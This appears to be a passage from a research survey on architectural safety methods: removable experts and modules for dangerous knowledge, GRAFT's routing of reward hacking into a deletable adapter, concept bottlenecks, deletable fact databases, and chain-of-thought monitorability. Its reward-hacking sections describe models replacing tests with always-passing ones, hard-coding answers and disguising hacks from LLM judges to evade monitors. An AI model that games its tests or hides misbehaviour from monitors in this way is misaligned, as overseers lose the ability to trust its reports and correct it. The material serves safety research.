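| WMDP-Bio after fine-tuning (%) | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU on the original model | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
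| REX, fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts, then excised | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

(The first row uses the same RMU settings as REX's cleanup, which differ slightly from those of the separately tuned RMU baseline.)

Members of the public who download the model don't have the new experts, so the middle row is the better guide to what later fine-tuning could restore. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the scores in that row are almost identical to the scores after excision alone (62.9 and 64.3), so fine-tuning on unrelated text seems to have undone the cleanup and little else. Excision still gave a lasting benefit of about 16 points over RMU alone in all three models, and it is the part of REX that a user can't reverse by training on unrelated data.

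Results for cybersecurity were better after fine-tuning. Qwen3.5 scored 27.3 per cent on WMDP-Cyber with REX's usual order of steps and 35.9 when fine-tuned without the experts, compared with 55.3 for the original model. But the full version for authorised users scored 50.3, so it lost some of the knowledge too.

### Attackers, the full model and rederived knowledge

Neither study tested a determined attacker with plenty of data. Roland and colleagues describe their half-million tokens as modelling "a limited adversary" and expect that more data would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models. The fine-tuning data in the REX study contained no life science, so the fine-tuning wasn't an attack. By contrast, Shilov and colleagues kept retraining their SGTM model until its knowledge of biology returned.

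Some public claims for GRAM go further than this evidence. AE Studio's newsletter issue *GRAM momentum edition* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal article in which co-author Judd Rosenblatt proposes that America build the best open-weight model with the dangerous capabilities removed. According to the newsletter, the article also says that a GRAM-trained model "held even when attackers tried to train it back in". The experiments behind this claim used models of at most 5 billion parameters and the same half-million tokens per subject.

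With both methods, a complete model also still exists somewhere. If a company serves GRAM from its own computers, it keeps all the modules so trusted customers can use them, and a stolen copy or a wrongly set switch would expose everything. A jailbreak can't reach a module that is off, which is an advantage over trained refusal. For open-weight models, the developer can delete the modules before publishing, so only its own copy is at risk. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

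As with SGTM, a user could supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, and a very capable model might work it out from what it still knows. The discussion of a LessWrong post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues raises this problem for both GRAM and data filtering. One reply there is that the developer of a hosted model can watch for large amounts of virology in the prompt, and that having a model read millions of tokens and rederive the answer is at least slower and more expensive than having it recall the answer. Developers can't monitor prompts once someone has downloaded the weights, so open models are protected only by the extra time and expense, which would be weak protection if models became much cheaper to run.

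Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, and they don't yet know how instruction training would affect the separation between modules. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and is "not sure it ever will be". The researchers say that putting GRAM into production would take considerable work and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. REX has the practical advantage of working on existing models, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* reports only experiments.

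## Confining reward hacking to a removable adapter

SGTM, GRAM and REX confine knowledge that comes from text, which a developer can label before training. Misbehaviour often doesn't come from such text, because a model can learn it from its own successful attempts at a task. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a method called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning) to try to collect such behaviour in a removable part of the model while the model is learning it.

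### Penalties and blind spots

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment where hacks are easy to tell from real solutions. The model receives two files. One contains an arithmetic puzzle, in which the model must reach a target number using each of several given numbers once, and the other contains the test that checks the answer. The model returns both files and earns the reward if its solution passes the test it returned. An attempt is a hack if it earns the reward without solving the original puzzle, for example by replacing the test with one that always passes.

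The obvious remedy is to penalize hacks that a monitor flags, which works well if the monitor catches them all. Every hack in Countdown-Code requires editing a file, so simply comparing the files finds every one. Khalifa and colleagues based penalties on such a check and held the hacking rate below 20 per cent in a model that otherwise hacked in 96 per cent of cases, while its real solutions kept improving.

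Penalties can fail if the monitor consistently misses a particular kind of hack. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, show why the pattern of errors matters. In their coding environment, an attempt gets 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and a flagged attempt loses 3. If the monitor misses one hack in ten at random, a hack scores 3.5 a tenth of the time and 0.5 otherwise. That averages 0.8, less than the 1.25 or so for an honest attempt. But if the missed hacks share a feature that the model can learn to reproduce, it can score 3.5 every time.

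Simulated monitors that made random errors and were 70 or 90 per cent accurate did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. When a language model acted as the judge, the trained model learned to make its hacks look innocent, and the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5 to 29 per cent. Three judges that played no part in training also became much worse at spotting these hacks, so adding a second judge would not have solved the problem.

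### How GRAFT routes the updates

GRAFT doesn't change the reward. It uses the monitor only to decide which weights learn from an attempt. The original model stays frozen, and the MLP layer in every block gains two small parallel MLPs, the retain adapter $g_R$ and the forget adapter $g_F$:

$$h_{out} = \text{MLP}(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)$$

In Qwen3-8B, each adapter has 64 neurons per layer, and together they add about 0.7 per cent to the model's parameters. As in GRAM, the architecture doesn't force anything into the removable part, so training has to put the reward hacking there.

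| Attempt | Adapters switched on | Adapters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Both | Both |
| Flagged | Both | Forget only, at double strength |
| Anchor training | Retain only | Retain only |

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. Anchor training prepares the model for the deletion by training it without that adapter, ideally on tasks where reward hacking is impossible.

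Doubling the update strength keeps the monitor from indirectly penalising the hacks it flags. If a flagged attempt updated only one of two equal adapters at normal strength, the model would learn flagged hacks about half as fast as unflagged ones, and training would again favour hacks that the monitor misses.

GRAFT also changes how training compares attempts. The model makes a group of attempts at each prompt, and the training algorithm, GRPO, calculates how much better or worse each one did than the group's average. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of this average:

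$$\hat a = \frac{r - \text{mean of the unflagged rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of all rewards}}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $\hat a$ more likely and attempts with a negative $\hat a$ less likely. Flagged hacks usually earn high rewards, so including them in the average would put most of the remaining attempts below it, and the retain adapter would learn mainly what to avoid.

### The colour of a banana

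In one test environment, a small model answers simple questions about objects. On questions about colour, a fault in the reward adds 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor detects all of them except "indeed". Suppose the penalty is 10, the baseline Ward and colleagues used here, and one group consists of the following four answers to "What color is a banana?"

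| Answer | Reward | Flagged | Reward with penalty | GRAFT: reward minus unflagged average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | 1.0 | −0.05 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | −8.9 | +0.05 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | 1.1 | +0.05 |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | Yes | −9.9 | −0.95 |

With the penalty, "indeed" gets the best score, and the trained model used it consistently. With GRAFT, "actually" and "indeed" get the same score, so the model gains nothing by avoiding the monitor.

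In the experiments, deleting GRAFT's forget adapter mostly removed the habit of hacking, although some of it should remain when the monitor misses hacks. In the example, the monitor didn't flag the "indeed" answer, so both adapters learn from it, and its positive score pushes the retain adapter towards the hack.

### Results with Qwen3-8B

The largest reinforcement learning experiment used Countdown-Code, where a model can hack by replacing the test, deleting the rule that it must use each number once, or swapping the puzzle for an easier one. The monitor detected only replaced tests. After fine-tuning on example solutions that included a few hacks, the model hacked on 4.7 per cent of attempts before reinforcement learning began.

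When trained with a penalty, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted the rule about the numbers in about 26 per cent of attempts. A developer who saw only the rewards and the monitor's flags would have chosen a penalty-trained model as the best alternative to GRAFT.

With GRAFT, the model replaced the test on up to 38 per cent of attempts while both adapters were on. Deleting the forget adapter cut hacking of all kinds to 1.6 per cent. On a version of the puzzle that offered no way to hack, the remaining model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning. A control run also deleted one of its two adapters at the end, but both had learned from every attempt. The control model solved as many puzzles but hacked on about 22 per cent of attempts, so the routing accounts for GRAFT's lower hacking rate.

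This experiment doesn't show that GRAFT can confine the kinds of hack that the monitor misses, because they never became common in the GRAFT runs. GRAFT also lost its lead when only half of the prompts allowed hacks. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model to hack during training and drops the instruction afterwards, then worked equally well.

The forget adapter learned something broader than how to replace a test. Ward and colleagues gave the model programming problems in a similar two-file format. With both adapters on, it hacked on 39.6 per cent of them, compared with 11.5 per cent before reinforcement learning. Most of these hacks hard-coded the expected answers, which the model could not have practised on the puzzles. Deleting the forget adapter lowered the rate to 9.9 per cent. But the hacking depended on the format. In four of five variants that looked less like the training prompts,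 the model with both adapters hacked about as rarely as the starting model.

### Six small environments

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, in six simple environments that included addition, sorting and the object questions. In some of these environments the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training, which makes those environments a better test of confinement. Models trained by penalising or discarding flagged attempts still hacked, but almost only in undetected ways. Models trained with GRAFT hacked least and still improved at the intended tasks, though often by less than models trained with the penalty.

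GRAFT still used some penalties here. Separate anchor tasks were hard to find for such a small model, so anchor training used the same environments and penalised flagged attempts. Anchor attempts made up a fifth of the total. In another version, the anchor prompts offered no way to hack. The final model then never hacked, even with 16 ordinary attempts for each anchor attempt, but its better task scores may have come from the anchor training alone.

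Without anchor training, the score on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of the six environments once the forget adapter was removed, and in a third it fell below the starting model's. The retain adapter never has to produce good answers alone when anchor training is left out, so the skill may end up partly in the forget adapter or depend on both. In Countdown-Code, however, leaving out anchor training made no significant difference (task performance was 77.8 per cent without it and 79.2 per cent with it). Ward and colleagues suspect that it would matter there too with longer training.

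### Fine-tuning a larger model on recorded hacks

The third experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of stronger models doing programming tasks in a terminal. Half of the recordings contained hacks. Only a fifth of these were labelled, and they trained the forget adapter alone. Nearly all the remaining data, 44 per cent of which was hacks, trained both adapters.

Ward and colleagues then tested the models on 99 new tasks, prompting them to look for ways to cheat. The GRAFT model never hacked, and it solved as many tasks honestly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The filtered model and the original Qwen3-32B each hacked on roughly 30 per cent of tasks. The version with two adapters but no routing hacked on about 80 per cent. Without the prompt, most methods hacked on fewer than 5 per cent of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT did. They did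 only one training run per method.

GRAFT surprisingly did better than perfect filtering. The filtered model never saw a hack in training, so keeping hacks out of the retain adapter could at best have matched it. The retain adapter may have learned to resist hacking. Suppose the forget adapter adds 5 to the score of a hack. To predict an honest recording while both adapters are on, the retain adapter has to subtract something, say 4. After the forget adapter is removed, the −4 remains and suppresses the original model's tendency to hack. If so, part of GRAFT's success comes from suppressing knowledge of how to cheat that the frozen model still has, and later training might undo that suppression. Ward and colleagues don't report a relearning test. They also point out that ignoring an instruction to hack is not always desirable, since a user may have a good reason to ask.

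### Why undetected hacks might end up in the forget adapter

Ward and colleagues suggest three explanations. One is that the model rarely tries undetected hacks because it already earns the full reward with detected ones. This fits the Qwen3-8B experiment, but it can't explain the fine-tuning result, where the recordings were fixed in advance, or the small environments in which undetected hacks kept appearing.

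Another is inoculation. If the forget adapter already makes undetected hacks likely, training on them changes the retain adapter less. In fine-tuning, the push to raise the correct next token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the forget adapter raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.8 to 0.1.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, provide independent evidence that this can work. They train an adapter on an unwanted trait, then freeze it while a second adapter learns from data that shows both the unwanted trait and a useful one. They then discard the first adapter. In nine set-ups, the basic version of this method strongly suppressed the unwanted trait, although the two adapters always learned from different datasets. The method also weakened the useful trait more than inoculation prompting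 did. But GRAFT did better than such a frozen adapter in the Qwen3-32B experiment, so inoculation by a fixed adapter probably doesn't fully explain GRAFT's results.

The remaining explanation is absorption, in which the forget adapter takes a larger share of each update because it already has relevant features. SGTM also relies on this effect. For example, if a hack activates a forget neuron at 3 and a retain neuron at 1, plain gradient descent changes the forget neuron's value vector three times as much as the retain neuron's.

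The evidence for absorption in GRAFT is weak. Ward and colleagues saw no strong separation of gradients between the two parts in exploratory runs, whereas *Beyond Data Filtering* did report one. One hint in favour of absorption is that they found LoRA adapters confined behaviour less well than separate MLPs, perhaps because two LoRA adapters both adjust the same matrix and so tend to learn the same things from unflagged attempts. In GRAM, however, the choice between LoRA adapters and MLPs hardly mattered.

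### When GRAFT should fail

Inoculation and absorption both require detected and undetected hacks to have something in common. If a monitor catches edited test files, the forget adapter might learn a general tendency to cheat on code. It is much less likely to learn to flatter a human grader, so if the reward also favoured flattery, the retain adapter would probably learn it. None of the experiments included hacks this different from each other.

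But GRAFT can fail even when the detected and undetected hacks differ by only a word. In the addition environment, the monitor normally caught answers containing "indeed" and missed those that used only the other three words. When Ward and colleagues swapped the detected and undetected words, the GRAFT model hacked about 60 per cent of the time. They suggest that GRAFT needs the monitor to catch a substantial share of the hacks. Before training, about four-fifths of the hacks in this environment contained "indeed", so the monitor probably missed most of them after the swap. But the monitor for the object questions also missed about four-fifths of the hacks at the start, and GRAFT worked there. The share that the monitor catches later in training may matter more.

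Random misses were less harmful. When the monitor flagged only a tenth of the hacks it could normally detect, GRAFT often still reduced hacking considerably, and it led to less hacking than the penalty method at every detection rate tested.

GRAFT can also fail to teach the intended task. In a harder version of the sorting environment, the model copied the unsorted list on every prompt. It never produced a sorted list that training could reward, so deleting the forget adapter left a model that had not learned to sort. A penalty did slightly better there because it lowered the reward for copying. Ward and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example, using some monitors for penalties and others for routing.

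The experiments used environments chosen with the knowledge that penalties backfire in them, so the results don't show how often this happens in practice. The reinforcement learning experiments covered only single responses, not long, multi-step tasks. In the fine-tuning experiment, labels were missing at random, whereas real monitors tend to miss particular kinds of hack. All the monitors were simple and rule-based. A language model judge might miss the most skilful hacks, which could have less in common with the crude ones it catches.

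## Architectures that force computation through readable parts

GRAM, REX and GRAFT rely on training to put the right knowledge or behaviour in a removable part. A stricter design would let information reach the output only through a part that people can read. Several designs aim at this, and they differ in what has to pass through the readable part, what can leak around it and how much performance they lose.

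### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model maps its input $x$ to scores $c$ for a list of named concepts, then computes the output $y$ from those scores alone:

$$c = g(x), \qquad y = f(c)$$

Koh and colleagues popularised the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One of their models grades arthritis in knee X-rays using scores for concepts such as bone spurs. If it misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct that score and the model recomputes the grade. The bottleneck is strict because $f$ receives only the concept scores, not the X-ray.

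The drawback is that somebody has to supply the concepts. Li and Huai (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* that labelling them takes expert knowledge and a lot of work. A language model can do the labelling instead, but it makes mistakes, so their method estimates how reliable each label is and takes this into account in training. The list of concepts also has to contain everything the output depends on. That may be feasible for grading X-rays, but a general language model writes about almost anything, and no list would cover it.

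Most work on text has therefore dealt with narrower tasks. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) reports that Text Bottleneck Models classify texts using plain-language concepts, often proposed by a language model, and that Sun and colleagues (2025) used concepts for classification and control in larger language models. Many of these methods need an explicit list of concepts or have a single concept stage near the output. When the only concept stage is near the output, an auditor can read the model's last step but not how it arrived at the concept scores.

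*Gated Concept Adapters* instead lets the model learn its own concept dimensions at several layers. This removes the need to write a list of concepts, but someone has to work out what each learned dimension means, and training doesn't guarantee that it means one thing. *From Found to Designed* (2026), a position paper, describes the ways to build concepts into language models. It does not rank them, because the best choice depends on the available compute, the need for later audits and how much change to the architecture a developer will accept.

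### Leakage through the scores

A concept score can carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model identifies birds, and two equally common species both have red wings and match on every other concept. If the scores are the same for both, the model can only guess between them, and its loss on the species is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Now suppose the model gives "red wings" a score of 0.99 for one species and 0.95 for the other. The loss on the concept is then only

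$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(\log 0.99 + \log 0.95) \approx 0.03$$

and the output stage can use the small difference to identify the species. If both stages train together, they have a strong incentive to do this.

Both scores still look correct to an auditor, but someone who rounds the 0.95 up to 1 may change the predicted species, even though the bird's wings were already red. Training the concept stage first, on concept labels alone, removes the incentive to encode the species in the scores. But the scores may still happen to differ between the species, and the output stage can learn to use that difference.

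Rounding every score to 0 or 1 blocks this particular code, but not every code. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations, and a model could use combinations that never occur in real birds to carry other information. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites work on removing leakage from these "hard" bottlenecks too.

### How a side channel defeats an edit

When the list of concepts is incomplete, a designer can recover performance by adding a side channel, a second route that carries information the concepts leave out. The output then depends on the side channel as well as the concepts.

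Suppose an email assistant holds back messages that contain medical data. The concept score $c$ is 1 for such messages and 0 for others. The side channel has learned a feature $u$ that is also 1 for such messages and 0 for others. The model holds a message if

$$(8-a)\,c + a\,u > 3$$

where $a$ is the weight that training has placed on the side channel. In the training data $c$ and $u$ are always equal, so the total for a message with medical data is 8 whatever the value of $a$. The training loss is therefore the same for every $a$, and nothing pushes the model to rely on the concept. The table shows what happens when an auditor sets $c$ to 0 for a message with medical data.

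| Weight on the side channel | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 0$ | 8: held | 0: sent |
| $a = 2$ | 8: held | 2: sent |
| $a = 4$ | 8: held | 4: held |

With $a = 4$, the concept score is accurate and the model uses it, but editing the score doesn't change the output. The concept and the side channel form an OR gate, so either one alone can produce the output, as with the two paths by which a model can recall a fact.

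Developers can try to keep the concept out of the side channel, for example by training a separate classifier to predict $c$ from the channel and penalising the channel when the classifier succeeds. This works only as well as the classifier, and the penalty can also remove useful information, such as a message's vocabulary, because it reveals medical content. Developers can also set $c$ at random during part of training and require the output to follow it. Because $c$ and $u$ then often differ, a large $a$ raises the loss. But the developer has to know what the output should be after each edit, which is much easier when the model decides whether to hold an email than when it writes text.

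### Fact stores outside the model

A narrower goal is to force only facts through a readable part. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models to look facts up in a database instead of remembering them. Later work calls these limited memory language models (LMLMs).

The method has three stages:

1. A language model goes through the training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and marks facts that consist of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birthplace, Ajaccio. The 54.6 million facts it finds become the database. In the text, a lookup now comes before each value.
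2. The new model trains on this text, but the looked-up values don't count towards the loss. If $M$ is the set of their positions, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

3. When the finished model writes a lookup, the software finds the closest match in the database and inserts its value into the text. The model then continues from there.

An LMLM with 382 million parameters wrote much more accurate biographies than an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same articles. On FactScore, which measures the share of claims in a biography that a trusted source supports, the LMLM scored 31.9 per cent and the ordinary model 14.0 per cent. Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large, scored 34.0 per cent. The two small models did about equally well on general language tests.

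A developer removes a fact by deleting its entry. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU's invented authors, with 5 per cent of the data as the forget set. Deletion passed TOFU's forget-quality test (p > 0.05) without reducing the model's general usefulness, whereas NPO reduced it somewhat. The loss on the looked-up answers had stayed high during training, which suggests that the model wasn't memorising them.

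*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed the restriction to entities and relations. Its database stores any short text that states a fact, and the model queries it with its last-layer activation instead of words. Training pulls this activation towards the vector for a matching question, such as "Where was Napoleon born?", and away from the vectors for other questions. On PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, models with 360 million parameters answered 46.5 per cent of questions correctly, against 26.6 per cent with the original design. Deletion worked on TOFU again.

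The change also made the passage less readable. In the original design, an auditor can read both the model's query and the answer it receives. In Co-LMLM, the query is a vector, so only the answer is in plain text.

### What stays in the weights

The architecture doesn't force either kind of model to use the database. The model itself triggers each lookup, and Feldman and colleagues found that forcing one before each answer improved scores by up to 9.3 points. Their annotators can also miss a mention of a fact, and the model then learns from that mention as usual, just as it learns from a document that a data filter misses.

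Feldman and colleagues prevented the model from making lookups to see what remained in the weights. The table shows their 360-million-parameter models trained on 90 billion tokens of web text.

| Score (%) | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM without lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
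| T-REx (completing a factual statement) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore (biographies) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The drop between the last two columns shows how much the model depends on its database. Comparing its scores without lookups to the ordinary model's is a better test of how little its weights contain, and those results are mixed. On TriviaQA, Co-LMLM scored half as high as the ordinary model, so training did keep many facts out of the weights. On PopQA the two scored nearly the same, probably because a model this small stores few obscure facts anyway. On T-REx, Co-LMLM scored about two-thirds as high, though some of these answers are easy to guess from the sentence.

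In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) ran 12,228 deletion tests on Zhao and colleagues' 382-million-parameter model, using the original database and twelve small ones of their own. For each fact, they deleted the entry and any version of it under another name, then asked the model about the fact both with lookups on and with lookups off.

With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11 per cent of cases. In Zhao and colleagues' own test, by contrast, the same kind of model still completed 38.5 per cent of T-REx statements without its database, compared with 52.0 per cent for the ordinary model. T-REx is an easier test, because the right word only has to be among the model's first five guesses. The audit's settings may also have lowered its figure, because they made the model more likely to write a lookup, and a switched-off lookup returned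 "unknown". The 0.11 per cent figure therefore measures how often the model gives a deleted answer in normal use. It is weaker evidence about what the weights contain, and neither study tried to recover deleted facts by fine-tuning.

With lookups on, more of the deleted facts came back, because the search found a similar entry:

| Database | Correct before deletion (%) | Correct after deletion (%) |
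|---|---|---|
| Original | about 46 | 0.7 |
| Small, one entry for each fact | about 33 | 3.7 |
| Small, with similar entries that have the same answer | about 33 | 13.6 |

In the last database, deleting the entry for the capital of the United States left another that gave Washington, D.C. as the seat of government, and the model used it to answer correctly. On deleted facts, the model kept about two-fifths of its original score. In another database, the closest remaining entry gave the country's largest city, so the model named New York as the capital. Deleting a fact can therefore lead to a false answer rather than "I don't know."

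Part of this bypass comes from the search settings, which made the software return the closest entry even when none was similar enough. A stricter search might block many of these answers, but it would also miss entries that the model needs for other questions. Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting every entry within a certain distance of the target, which has the same trade-off.

This kind of bypass is still better, because an auditor can list the entries that lead to an answer and delete them, whereas nobody can list the routes through an ordinary model's weights. The method's main limitation for safety is that Zhao and colleagues' database holds simple facts about entities, while much dangerous knowledge consists of procedures and skills, which GRAM and REX try to remove by subject. All the models trained from scratch for these studies had fewer than 400 million parameters, and Feldman and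 colleagues leave open how to update the database once a model has been fine-tuned.

### Separate streams and sparse weights

Other designs try to keep their parts distinct enough for people to study, without naming what passes through each one. *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the residual stream in two. One stream carries the tokens and their symbolic structure, the other carries meaning that depends on context, and the model combines them only at the output.

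Kerce and Fox compared this design with standard transformers in six-layer models. Heads with a recognisable symbolic function persisted through the final layers of the split model but disappeared by the third layer of a standard one. They also suppressed the heads that respond to how recent a token is, which should leave the model's handling of meaning intact if the two functions are separate. The damage to meaning was 0.16 standard deviations in the split model and 0.67 in the standard one, so the separation reduced the side effects by about three-quarters but did not eliminate them. Too much separation was harmful, since the share of heads that behaved consistently fell to zero in the most constrained versions.

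A companion paper, *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), measures the increase in loss in a model with 29 million parameters, where attention writes only to the token stream and MLP layers write only to the context stream. The loss rose by 8 per cent when all the attention heads were kept independent of one another, and by 2.5 per cent when they were allowed a limited exchange. With the exponent of 0.1 from the earlier compute example, a 2.5 per cent higher loss is equivalent to losing about 22 per cent of the training compute, and an 8 per cent higher loss to losing about 54 per cent, though the true exponent for these models may differ.

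With a split stream, an auditor knows which half of the model's running state to examine for a broad type of information, but the split doesn't give any particular concept its own location. A plan to deceive the user would presumably be somewhere in the context stream, along with everything else the model has inferred from the text.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections instead, training models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, they then removed every part of the model the task didn't need. The remaining circuit was often small enough for a person to follow connection by connection. Sparser weights made models easier to understand but less capable. Making the models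 larger improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Sparsity makes bypasses easier to find, because a circuit with few connections has few possible routes around any part of it. But training still determines where each computation happens, and a second circuit for the same task could exist elsewhere. Neither approach has been tested at close to the scale of the Claude models in which the J-space formed without anyone designing it.

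### Written reasoning

Ordinary transformers already force long serial computations through a readable part, the text they write. Each layer can use only what lower layers produced, at the current token or earlier ones. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps a model can chain together before it writes a token, however much text it has read. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. If each layer does one step, a calculation with 200 dependent steps in a 50-layer model needs at least four passes, so it has to go through the text at least three times. Computations that fit into one pass don't have to go through the text, and the text may not explain longer ones in a way people can follow. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring this written reasoning alongside other safety methods, and warns that developers'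 decisions could make it less readable.

Reading a model's written reasoning does help at present. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition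 student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it managed only 6-minute problems. The limit on serial steps still holds, but models can now do much more useful work within it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architectural changes also improved reasoning without written steps, and the researchers expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.
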